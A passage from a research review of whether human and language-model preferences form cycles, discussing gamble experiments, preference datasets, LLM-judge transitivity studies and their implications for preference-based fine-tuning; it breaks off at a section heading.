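Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, tested the result with a model in which each person has either one of the six rankings or one of the two cycles, and each pair has its own error rate. He found convincing evidence of real cycles in 3 of the 11 triples, and estimated that 34%, 38% and 51% of people had them. The 51% estimate is for the triple above, where the model fits the data poorly. Across all 11 triples, an average of 18% of people had a real cycle in the unexpected direction, while the evidence for cycles in the predicted direction was weak. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that the reanalysis generally supports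 the original finding.

A group average of 18% could mean that a few people always cycle or that many do so occasionally. To find out, Birnbaum had 22 people make each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions, using the same kind of gambles. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. Fourteen changed their preferences between sessions, as Regenwetter and colleagues proposed, but this switching does not explain all the cycles. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's lottery task and also found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in a predictable way.

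Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from noise. People take longer over close decisions, so a quick choice indicates a strong preference at that moment. Suppose someone usually picks x over y. If the rare choices of y are very fast, the person might still value y more on average, with noise tipping many close decisions toward x. Their theorem rules out that possibility if, for every time limit, the person picks x within the limit at least as often as y.

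Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets, in which 60 and 30 people had repeatedly compared gambles much like Tversky's. In the first, the method determined every preference in 21% of the possible loops of three or more gambles, and 19% of those loops were cycles. In the second, the figures were 54% and 14%. They conclude that noise cannot explain these cycles. But the theorem concerns exact choice rates and response-time distributions, and the data contain only 12 or 20 choices per pair in each condition, so some of the cycles could still be sampling error.

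In the first data set, the most common cycles went in the opposite direction to the one Tversky predicted. When two gambles were similar, people accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, but when the gambles differed more, they preferred the larger prize. In the second data set, several common cycles went in the direction Tversky predicted. Together with Butler and Pogrebna's result, this suggests that researchers can design options that produce cycles but can't yet reliably predict the direction of those cycles.

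### From gambles to texts

Tversky's explanation could apply to model responses, which also differ on several attributes. The labeler described earlier follows the same rule, preferring the shorter of two responses unless the longer one is much more complete. The formula for noise and the need for repeated judgments also apply to labelers.

The rates of cyclic choice in these experiments don't carry over to preference labeling. Tversky, and Butler and Pogrebna, built their gambles to produce cycles, and Tversky warned that experimenters are unlikely to find consistent cycles without a theory to guide the choice of options. Labelers usually compare whatever responses the model wrote. However, Tversky defended people's shortcuts on the ground that the world is not normally designed to exploit them, and training a policy to beat an opponent comes closer to exploiting them.

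Labelers also read one response and then the other, whereas people choosing between gambles can compare two or three quantities side by side. Tversky expected people who see options one at a time to evaluate each as a whole. This amounts to giving each option a score, which rules out cycles. Even with gambles, the results may depend on who or what is choosing. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles to ten Llama language models and found few violations of transitivity.

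Averaging over labelers can also remove individual cycles from the preference function. Suppose a share s of labelers prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If all the others rank the responses A, B, C, then A beats C at a rate of 1 − s, so a majority cycle requires s to be above one half. If the others are spread evenly over the six possible rankings, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each at a rate of 1/2 + s/2, so any positive s produces a majority cycle. If s is 18%, Birnbaum's average, there is no majority cycle in the first case and a cycle with 59% majorities in the second.

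It is also unclear whether people would want a policy to reflect their cyclic preferences. Most of Tversky's participants said that preferences should be transitive, and one who saw his own cycles said, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." Tversky cites a 1965 study in which people tended to revise such choices to make them consistent. If labelers would do the same, a policy that mixes responses because of a cycle is based on judgments they would take back. But the participant who thought he had made a mistake called ignoring small differences a reasonable way to choose when Tversky explained the rule to him.

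## Cycles in human ratings of model responses

Millions of human choices between model responses are public, and they are more relevant to fine-tuning than choices between gambles are. But almost none of them can show a cycle, because of how the datasets pair responses. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from comparisons between whole models or from how often labelers agree with each other and with themselves.

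### What a test needs

The smallest cycle has three responses, so a test needs at least three responses to one prompt. Labelers have to compare every pair separately, because a ranking or a set of scores cannot record a cycle. Each pair also needs several labels, because chance can make transitive preferences look cyclic. If preferences are transitive and 70% of labelers favor the better response in every pair, 21% of triples will look cyclic with one label per pair, 17% with the majority of three labels, and about 5% with the majority of fifteen. A test for cycles within individuals needs the same person to judge all three pairs, preferably more than once.

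The table compares seven public sources of human judgments with this design. HH-RLHF (Anthropic), HelpSteer (Nvidia) and MultiPref (Allen Institute for AI) are datasets for training models. PRISM records ratings by 1,396 people. Chatbot Arena and Inclusion Arena are platforms that rank models by users' votes, and LFQA-HP-1M contains preferences between long answers to questions.

| Dataset | What people do | Separate choices on all pairs of three responses | Several labels per pair |
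|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | choose between two responses | no | no |
| HelpSteer | score each response by itself | no | no |
| MultiPref | choose between two responses | no | yes |
| PRISM | score two to four responses on one screen | no | no |
| Chatbot Arena | choose between two responses | no | no |
| Inclusion Arena | pick the best of two or three responses | no | no |
| LFQA-HP-1M | mostly vote on comments in online forums | almost never | rarely |

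Chatbot Arena does not collect the comparisons needed to detect a cycle among answers to the same prompt. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, the platform picks two anonymous models to answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The next visitor writes a different prompt, so no one compares either answer with a third. Inclusion Arena sometimes shows three responses, but the user picks only a winner, so the vote does not rank the other two.

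Two smaller collections come closer. The Chatbot Arena team also released about 3,300 expert votes on six models' answers to 80 fixed questions. Each question has 15 pairs of answers, so the average pair has fewer than three votes. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), each group of three workers judged 30 randomly chosen pairs of responses to one instruction. If those pairs came from 13 responses, the number workers ranked in another part of the study, about 15 triples per group would have all three comparisons. Cycles could be counted in either collection, but with only about three labels per pair, most of them could be noise.

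### Why ranking several responses hides cycles

InstructGPT's labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses at a time, which rules out most of the outcomes that separate pairwise choices allow. Four responses form six pairs, and choosing the better response in each pair can produce 64 outcomes. Only 24 match a ranking, and the other 40 all contain a cycle. With nine responses, there are about 69 billion possible outcomes and 362,880 rankings. A labeler whose pairwise choices would have formed a cycle has to resolve it before submitting a ranking, so the data can't show that it existed. Letting labelers mark ties doesn't help, because a ranking with ties still can't place A above B, B above C and C above A.

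If several people ranked the same responses, their majorities could still form a cycle, as in Condorcet's example.

### Direct measurements

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) is the most promising source by size, with 1.3 million human preferences on about 300,000 questions. But Jahan and colleagues tested transitivity only for three LLM judges and give no rate for people. GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4 in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5 in 15.3%. These rates exclude triples in which the first two choices already rule out a cycle, so a judge that guessed would violate transitivity in well over the usual 25% of cases.

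The rate of cycles in this dataset's human preferences would mean little anyway. Its largest source, SHP-2, infers preferences from Reddit and Stack Exchange. If a comment was written later than another but has a higher score, SHP-2 counts it as preferred. The preferred comment always has the higher score, so these preferences can't form a cycle. The other two sources had at most about 53,000 preferences before filtering, so at least 95% of the labels come from SHP-2.

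Four searches of arXiv found no study that reports how often people's choices among responses to one prompt form a cycle, or whether those choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. The searches did not cover PubMed, news or the wider web, so such a study may exist. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), which tests LLM judges for transitivity, also mentions the "absence of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences".

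Researchers have nevertheless described cycles as common, or built datasets of them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a large preference dataset and the reward models trained on it, calls human preferences "often intransitive", citing earlier work. Its curation process corrects or gives less weight to labels that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. This may be sensible if most cycles are mistakes, but it leaves fewer cycles in the finished dataset than in the original labels. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests a general preference model on cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from an AI. A typical cycle compares A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness, and C with A on honesty again. No labeler expressed these cycles, which result from changing the criterion between comparisons.

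### Cycles among whole models

Leaderboard votes can show whether models beat one another in a cycle, which is a different question from whether preferences among responses are cyclic. A model's win rate pools votes over many prompts, so models can form a cycle even when preferences among responses are transitive, as policies did in the example with the numbers 1 to 9. Preferences among responses can also be cyclic when models form no cycle, because cycles that run in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel out.

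*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares ranking methods using 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models. It takes triples in which one model won most of its votes against a second, and the second won most of its votes against a third, and checks whether each method ranks the three models in that order. Bradley-Terry did so for 77.29% of triples, and Elo, a rating system from chess, for 68.24%. The remaining 22.71% for Bradley-Terry is not a cycle rate, because a ranking can put three models in the wrong order even if their majorities are consistent, just as Bradley-Terry placed red above blue in the color example.

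The number of actual cycles was much smaller. Daynauth and colleagues counted 393 three-model cycles. The 57 models make 29,260 triples, so if every pair of models met, 1.3% of triples were cyclic. In SLAM, a dataset of 2,858 comparisons among 11 models on specialized tasks, 19 of 165 triples were cyclic, or 11.5%. Daynauth and colleagues tested both counts against random choice, which would make a quarter of triples cyclic. The test shows that voters were not guessing, but it does not distinguish real cycles from sampling error. With SLAM's roughly 52 comparisons per pair, a model that truly wins 55% of the time comes out behind about a fifth of the time. If many of the models were that close, sampling error alone could explain the 19 cycles.

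In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) checked four Chatbot Arena leaderboards for weak stochastic transitivity, using only models with public prices. It held for text and search but failed for image generation and for questions about images. Gharat and colleagues call such violations "quite common" in real preference data. But in the image-generation cycle, model B beat D 52% of the time, D beat C 52%, and C beat B 51%. It takes about 6,800 votes to be 95% confident that a model with a 51% win rate is really ahead, so this cycle could easily be noise. All four leaderboards also had a Condorcet winner. Among the image generators it was model A, which won at least 60% of its votes against every other model, so the cycle does not affect which model ranks first.

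A more sensitive test uses the sizes of the majorities. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add up along a chain, so around any loop

logit P(A ≻ B) + logit P(B ≻ C) + logit P(C ≻ A) = 0.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) tested this on 15,001 Arena votes among 32 models, excluding ties. The part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of their weighted sum of squares. This share averaged 2.5% in 2,000 simulated datasets where Bradley-Terry held exactly, and it would reach 4.2% by chance less than 1% of the time. Xing calls this part cyclic, but it can exist without a majority cycle. In the version of the sky example where A beats C 55% of the time, the log-odds around the loop sum to about 1.05 even though A beats both the others. The misfit was also small, roughly 0.001 bits per vote after correcting for noise, and the evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties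 counted as half a win for each model.

Similarity between models can explain some of this misfit without any cycles. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* and found that the stronger of two closely related models wins by more than their scores imply. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Both figures favor the 70B model and differ only in the margin. For unrelated models, head-to-head results matched the predictions from results against other models almost exactly. Bakshi and colleagues also found that a statistical model that can represent cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry.

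Another approach gives each model two ratings, u and v, instead of one. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusion Arena*, fitted

P(i beats j) = σ(uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ).

If every v is 1, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. It can also represent cycles. For example, if we plot three models equally spaced on a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin, each beats the next 70% of the time. On Inclusion Arena, which collects votes inside two consumer apps, the fitted values of v were all close to 1, so the two-dimensional ratings showed almost no cyclic structure. The values for Chatbot Arena were more spread out, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign of possible cycles. But if every v is positive, a majority prefers the model with the larger ratio u/v in every pair, so there can be no cycle however much v varies.

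### How often labelers agree

Under the earlier noise formula, the share of cyclic triples is half the rate at which two labels on the same pair disagree, so agreement rates give a rough estimate of how many cycles to expect. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), an experiment on human evaluation of language models, labelers agreed about 70% of the time. At that rate, with one label per pair, about 15% of triples would be cyclic even if the population's preferences were transitive. The figure is about 11% if Bradley-Terry holds and the two pairs of neighboring responses are equally close. Both figures are approximate because labelers could also declare a tie. So a dataset with one label per pair and 10% or 15% cyclic triples would be no evidence of cyclic preferences.

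People disagree with each other partly because they are careless and partly because their tastes differ. Asking the same person twice removes the differences in taste. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose doing this routinely to check labelers. In their model, a labeler judges a share η of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. If careful judgments never change, the labeler gives the same answer twice with probability 1/2 + η/2, so one who judges 90% of pairs carefully repeats 95% of answers. They also cite reports of label noise above 20% in many preference datasets. If each pair is labeled once, an error rate of 20% on every pair would make 16% of triples cyclic.

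Few datasets include the repeated items that this check needs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of human ratings of how harmful prompts are. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

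| Dataset | Similar pairs by the same person | Inconsistent | Median person's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

For the PRISM median to be so much higher than the overall rate, people with many similar pairs must have been unusually consistent. Some inconsistencies were extreme. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

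These rates describe changes in score, which reverse a choice between two responses only when their scores are close. A 15-point drop in the higher score reverses a choice between responses rated 60 and 55, but not between responses rated 90 and 40. A person's ratings can therefore be quite unstable while most of their choices stay the same. If the rates did apply to choices, noise would make about 10% of triples cyclic in PRISM and 18% in PluriHarms.

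Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They attributed 57% of these to people having no real preference, as with the greeting. Such labels are close to coin flips, so they add cycles to the data without adding any to the preference function.

In another 32% of the cases, people seemed to form a view on the spot, depending on what they noticed. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such shifts could produce real cycles if different attributes decide different comparisons, as in Tversky's explanation. For example, comparing the neutral answer with a one-sided one might draw attention to balance, while comparing it with a frank one might draw attention to evasiveness.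 The ratings show that such shifts occur, but not that they follow a pattern that would form a cycle.

### Disagreement between groups of labelers

Researchers have shown that groups of labelers could produce a majority cycle, but only with invented populations. Maura-Rivero and colleagues, for example, simulated Condorcet's three equal groups with colors as the options, which guaranteed a cycle. None of the human datasets discussed here has shown such a cycle.

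Disagreement among labelers is by itself weak evidence that their combined preferences would form a cycle. If labelers fall into two groups, each with a single shared ranking, the larger group wins every comparison and there is no cycle. With three such groups and three responses, a cycle requires that no group is a majority and that the groups' rankings are rotations of one another. Groups that are divided internally can produce cycles in other ways, but this also depends on the particular preferences their members hold, not just on how much they differ.

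To show that combining groups' preferences produces a cycle, researchers would need each group's win rates on all three pairs drawn from the same three responses. Each group's preferences would have to be transitive, and the combined majority preferences would have to form a cycle. PRISM includes people from many countries, but they mostly rated answers to prompts they had written themselves. MultiPref has several people's labels on the same pair, but does not have all three pairs for any set of three responses.

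## Cycles in the judgments of language models

The Nash objective requires a win rate for any two responses the policy might generate, and the policy generates new ones throughout training. Human labelers can't keep up, so many implementations get their comparisons from an LLM judge or a learned preference model. Any cycles in those comparisons are therefore cycles in the preferences of the judge or model, which people may or may not share.

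Extra labels can correct a human labeler's careless mistake, because the labeler will probably answer differently next time. An LLM judge that always gives its most likely answer repeats a mistake whenever it is given the same input, and the training algorithm can't distinguish that mistake from a preference. Swapping the order of the two responses or rewording the instructions is more informative than repeating the same input, since neither change should affect which response is better.

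### Two OpenAI judges on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 prompts for ranking language models. An LLM judge compares each model's responses with those of one fixed baseline model, which gives a reliable ranking only if the judge's preferences are transitive. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. For each prompt, they had the judge compare every pair of responses from three models. The order of the responses often affects a judge's preference, so they used position switching, showing each pair in both orders, twice per order, and averaging the judge's probabilities.

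Their hard measure is the share of prompts on which the three results violate transitivity. It counts any average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, which produces violations that are not cycles. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 52%, B to C with 52% and A to C with 54%. Bradley-Terry fits these rates almost exactly, but under the tie rule A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C, which counts as a violation. An appendix repeats the count without the tie rule, so that only cycles count as violations.

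| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with tie rule | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One far ahead of two similar models | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| One far behind two similar models | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All similar | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

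Most of the violations under the tie rule are therefore near-ties. By the earlier noise formula, a judge with a fixed ranking and 97% accuracy on each pair would produce cycles at about the highest rate here, 2.86%.

The order of the responses seems to explain nearly all of these cycles. With the three similar models, GPT-4-Turbo changed its choice on about 40% of pairs when the order changed. It made the same three choices in both orders on 217 prompts, only one of which had a cycle. The other 22 cycles came from the remaining 588 prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is not the only cause and that a judge's own criteria can be cyclic when responses are similar in quality, but for this set of models that conclusion depends on a single prompt.

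GPT-3.5-Turbo had a much stronger position bias, which affected at least one comparison on over 96% of prompts. Averaging over both orders left most of its comparisons nearly tied, with win rates close to 50%. Yet the small preferences that remained rarely formed cycles. Xu and colleagues suspect that these preferences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses. A judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle, so a low cycle rate doesn't prove that a model judges well.

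Their soft measure is how far the win rates are from what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Under that model, log-odds add up along a chain, so any two of the three win rates predict the third. Xu and colleagues predict each pair's win rate this way and compare it with the actual rate using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two agree. The average divergence over the three pairs was between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

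Position bias can also raise this measure, because the formula computes the divergence for each presentation before averaging. For example, a judge might pick the first response 99% of the time, whatever the responses contain. If A appears before B, and both appear before C, the judge prefers A and B to C at the same rate. Bradley-Terry therefore predicts that the judge will pick A over B half the time, but the judge picks A 99% of the time.

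When GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from 20 models, both measures were highest among models of similar quality. This matters for Nash training because the policy often competes against itself or a recent version, so most comparisons are between similar responses.

GPT-4-Turbo's overall judgments of the 20 models contained no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible triples. A cycle appeared when Xu and colleagues used one call per pair in a random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. They also describe a milder violation, in which GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo beat it 72% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model predicts 68% for the last figure, while strong stochastic transitivity allows 68% or more.

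To make rankings more stable, they compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for response length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The scores gave a ranking closer to the human one than comparison with a fixed baseline did, although the judge's preferences did not fit Bradley-Terry exactly.

These results come from old judges. The study's version of GPT-4-Turbo dates from November 2023, and both models are far weaker than the best available in late 2026.

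### Keeping the judge's probabilities

Recording only a judge's final choice discards information in its probabilities. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. If we record only which response it favors each time, A and B win once each and tie. Averaging the probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. Breaking many such ties arbitrarily would add cycles that are not in the probabilities.

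*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the average of a judge's output distribution gives more accurate judgments than its most likely answer. Xu and colleagues also found a small benefit from using probabilities. Without the length correction, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities had a rank correlation of 85.4% with Chatbot Arena, compared with 84.4% for scores fitted to its choices.

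Asking the judge to reason before it answers can increase the number of violations. On the three similar models, reasoning made GPT-4-Turbo's choices less dependent on order, but the number of prompts with a violation rose from 23 to 47, counted without the tie rule. This is likely because reasoning pushes the final probabilities toward 0 or 1, an effect that the work on judgment distributions also reports. If the judge then picks different winners in the two orders, the average is close to 0.5, and tiny differences decide which model wins. Giving the judge a checklist of evaluation criteria left the count without the tie rule at 23.

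### Cycle rates on other tasks

Similar rates appear when language models rank people for scarce services. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters decide which of two households was more at risk of homelessness, or which of two emergency patients should be seen first. They report the coefficient of consistency,

ζ = 1 − (number of cyclic triples) / (largest possible number).

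In a large set, at most about a quarter of triples can be cyclic, so the share of cyclic triples is roughly (1 − ζ)/4. The values of ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of triples were cyclic. The models saw each pair in a random order, so some of these cycles may come from position bias.

The rates that Jahan and colleagues found for judges of long answers look higher only because they exclude some triples. If the responses in each triple were in random order, those rates correspond to about 2% to 6% of all triples.

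Pokharel and colleagues also conclude that the language models' errors do not behave as Bradley-Terry predicts, but their method does not support this. They compare the share of cyclic triples as the number of items grows, which falls toward zero in their Bradley-Terry simulation but stays flat in the data from the models. Each item they add to the simulation widens the range of scores, so most triples become easy to order. For the real data, they instead drew random subsets of a fixed set of people. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the full set, so the expected share stays the same whatever produces the cycles, even for a judge that follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

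Of the three models, Llama had the fewest cycles on every dataset. Qwen had the most on three of the four datasets, yet its overall rankings were the most repeatable from run to run. Training on scores may therefore be stable even with a judge that produces more cycles than other models.

In the 2025 benchmark by Song and colleagues, gambles produced few violations, all of them in Llama versions tuned for chat or for following instructions. Moral choices produced more. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) presented five models with pairs of one-sentence scenarios and asked which was morally worse. Each scenario violated one of seven values, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. Each model made 12 sets of 21 choices, covering six sets of scenarios, from more to less severe, in two presentation orders.

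Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each choice directly from the model's distribution over its first output token. These probabilities have no sampling error, so any cycle is a real property of the model's output for that exact input. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 sets, and the other 24 contained at least one cycle. GPT-5.2 had cycles in two of its 12 sets, DeepSeek V3.2 had them in three, and Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast had them in 19 of their combined 36. All five models answered without reasoning first.

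The failure rate of 24 out of 60 sets is comparable to the results on the other tasks, where a few percent of triples were cyclic, because each set contains 35 triples and fails if any one of them is cyclic. If a model had a fixed ranking of the seven scenarios and made independent errors on 3.4% of choices, about 40% of sets would contain a cycle.

Most of the structure also depended on the order of presentation. Reversing every pair changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases, and in eight it changed whether there was a cycle. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least serious. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, the cycles disappeared for four of the five models. Llama 4 still had cycles in 11 of 35 triples, while coin flips would produce about nine.

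### Violations of strong transitivity

A more sensitive test uses the size of the win rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, or which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas. Every model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task several times, with four versions of the instructions and with each pair in both orders.

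To test strong stochastic transitivity, Chawla and colleagues put the items in order of their Borda scores. For items i, j and k in that order, the deficit is

max(max(p_ij, p_jk) − p_ik, 0),

where p_ij is the rate at which the model chooses i over j. The deficit is zero if the triple satisfies strong transitivity. Sampling error alone would produce some deficits, so they simulated 1,000 datasets in which the win rate depended only on the gap between two Borda scores. They then repeated the test separately for each version of the instructions and each order, so that mixing these conditions could not cause the violations.

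The average deficit exceeded the simulated average in every condition Chawla and colleagues report. The median excess for a given model and task ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. They conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices.

That conclusion is too strong. Strong transitivity can fail even when a single ranking agrees with every majority, as in the sky example, where A beats C 55% of the time. This can happen just because the model finds A against C harder to judge than the other two comparisons. Some of the violations are true cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But the average deficit combines both kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how common cycles are.

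The result supports a different argument for using the Nash objective in fine-tuning. Reward maximization can miss the Condorcet winner when preferences satisfy weak but not strong transitivity, as the color example showed. A judge like those Chawla and colleagues tested could cause that problem without producing any cycles.

### A mixture of rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose for language models what Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people, that one chooser switches between several consistent rankings. Their model gives each ranking k a weight π_k, a set of scores θ_k and a share α_k of choices made at random. The probability of choosing i over j is

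p_ij = Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

They allow up to five rankings and summarize the result with the effective number of components, exp(−Σ π_k log π_k). This number is 2 for two equally common rankings and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split. The table shows it for the moral dilemmas, alongside the excess deficit in strong transitivity.

| Who chose | Effective components | Median excess deficit (points) |
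|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 3.9 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.3 |

(The fit for Qwen 2.5 14B did not converge well.)

The human figure comes from three components. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favors sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favors sparing doctors and executives who obey the law, and the third has no simple description. These weights describe the combined choices of many people, so they do not show that any one person has several rankings.

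If multiple rankings caused the violations, models with more components should tend to have larger deficits, but the table shows no such pattern. Gemma 4 31B has a single component but still violates strong transitivity, and GPT-OSS 20B has nearly four components but the smallest deficit. The two columns do not use exactly the same data, because Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to choices pooled over instructions and orders. Some components may therefore reflect how the model responds to a particular wording or order rather than a distinct set of values.

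The mixture usually matched or outperformed a single set of Bradley-Terry scores at predicting pairs left out of the fit, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But better prediction doesn't show that the components are real. The fit uses only win rates, and very different collections of rankings can produce the same win rates, as in the earlier example with three responses. Identifying the components therefore depends on the assumed form of the model. Chawla and colleagues recovered up to four components well in simulated data, but they generated those data from the same model.

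The city comparisons also show that a component can reflect a consistent mistake. Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two components, which together carry 41% of the weight, and 41st in its main component. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the differences in values they see in the moral dilemmas.

### Remove the cycles or keep the rankings apart

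Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, treat cycles as errors in the data used to train judges. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses from 14 models in both orders, and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. They then looked for groups of responses in which a chain of wins and ties leads from any response to any other. Within each group, they ranked the responses by how many comparisons each had won or tied, and removed the labels that disagreed with this ranking, which were about 20% of the data.

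When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained as a judge on the filtered data instead of the full data, the share of responses in a non-transitive group fell from 64.28% to 50.50%. These figures are high because they count responses rather than triples, and because ties can link a whole group. For example, if A beats C but both tie with B, all three count as non-transitive. Removing a random 20% of the data had little effect on this measure, so the gain in consistency came from the choice of labels to remove.

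It is less clear that the filter made the judge more accurate. Averaged over five training sets, agreement with human labels rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four questions out of roughly 650. Yu and colleagues did not include the randomly filtered version in that comparison. Training on data without cycles should reduce the judge's cycles whether or not the removed cycles were errors, so only the human labels test whether they were.

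The filter would remove real cycles as readily as mistaken ones. If three responses beat one another in a cycle and do equally well against all others, they have the same number of wins. The procedure then treats all three pairs as ties and discards the judge's labels on them. In larger groups, it replaces cycles with a ranking by number of wins, which is close to how reward fitting ranks responses when there is one label per pair. A developer who trains a judge this way has therefore replaced most cycles with a ranking before choosing an objective. The Nash objective could still help where Bradley-Terry fits badly, but few cycles would remain for it to handle.

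If the cycles come from several coherent rankings, filtering discards information that a developer may want. Chawla and colleagues warn that treating a model's preferences as a single function averages over rankings that different users might endorse. The same objection applies to the Nash objective, which uses only the combined win rates and so can't recover the separate rankings. A more direct response is to fit a set of scores for each ranking, as some methods for groups of labelers do, and then decide which scores should apply to which users.

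The weights would also need a new justification. In human data, a component's weight is some evidence of how common a view is, which is a reason to give that view some influence, but a judge's weights only describe how often the judge answers in a certain way. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the largest human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68. Gemma 3 12B's components matched neither of the two main human ones, so mixing responses in proportion to them would not represent any known group of users.

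The results of Wasson and colleagues count against the mixture explanation more directly. Only 13 of their 60 sets of choices were compatible with any mixture of rankings. Each component in the model of Chawla and colleagues is a mixture of rankings, because drawing rankings at random can produce both Bradley-Terry choices and coin flips. The other 47 sets therefore rule out that model with any number of components, at least for those inputs. But after averaging over sets and orders, four of the five models became compatible with a mixture, including Gemini, which had no compatible sets among its 12. Averaging compatible sets always gives a compatible result, but averaging incompatible sets can give one too, so a good fit to pooled data is weak evidence that a model draws on several rankings.

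If a cycle depends on the order in which the judge sees the responses, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders is a more obvious remedy than filtering or a mixture. It takes twice as many calls but requires no decision about which preferences to discard. Developers can check for remaining cycles before they start training. Pokharel and colleagues recommend comparing every pair in a small sample, which means 435 pairs for 30 items. Developers could then ask several people to judge the triples that are still cyclic, to see whether human preferences form the same cycles.

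## Preference models that can represent cycles, and how well they fit real data

Filtering out a judge's cycles makes sense if the cycles are errors. If they are real preferences, the developer needs a general preference model to pass them on to training, because a reward model cannot represent them. Researchers have built several such models, and some match held-out labels more often than Bradley-Terry models do. This is indirect evidence of cyclic preferences only if the models predict better because they can represent cycles.

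### Classifiers that take both responses as input

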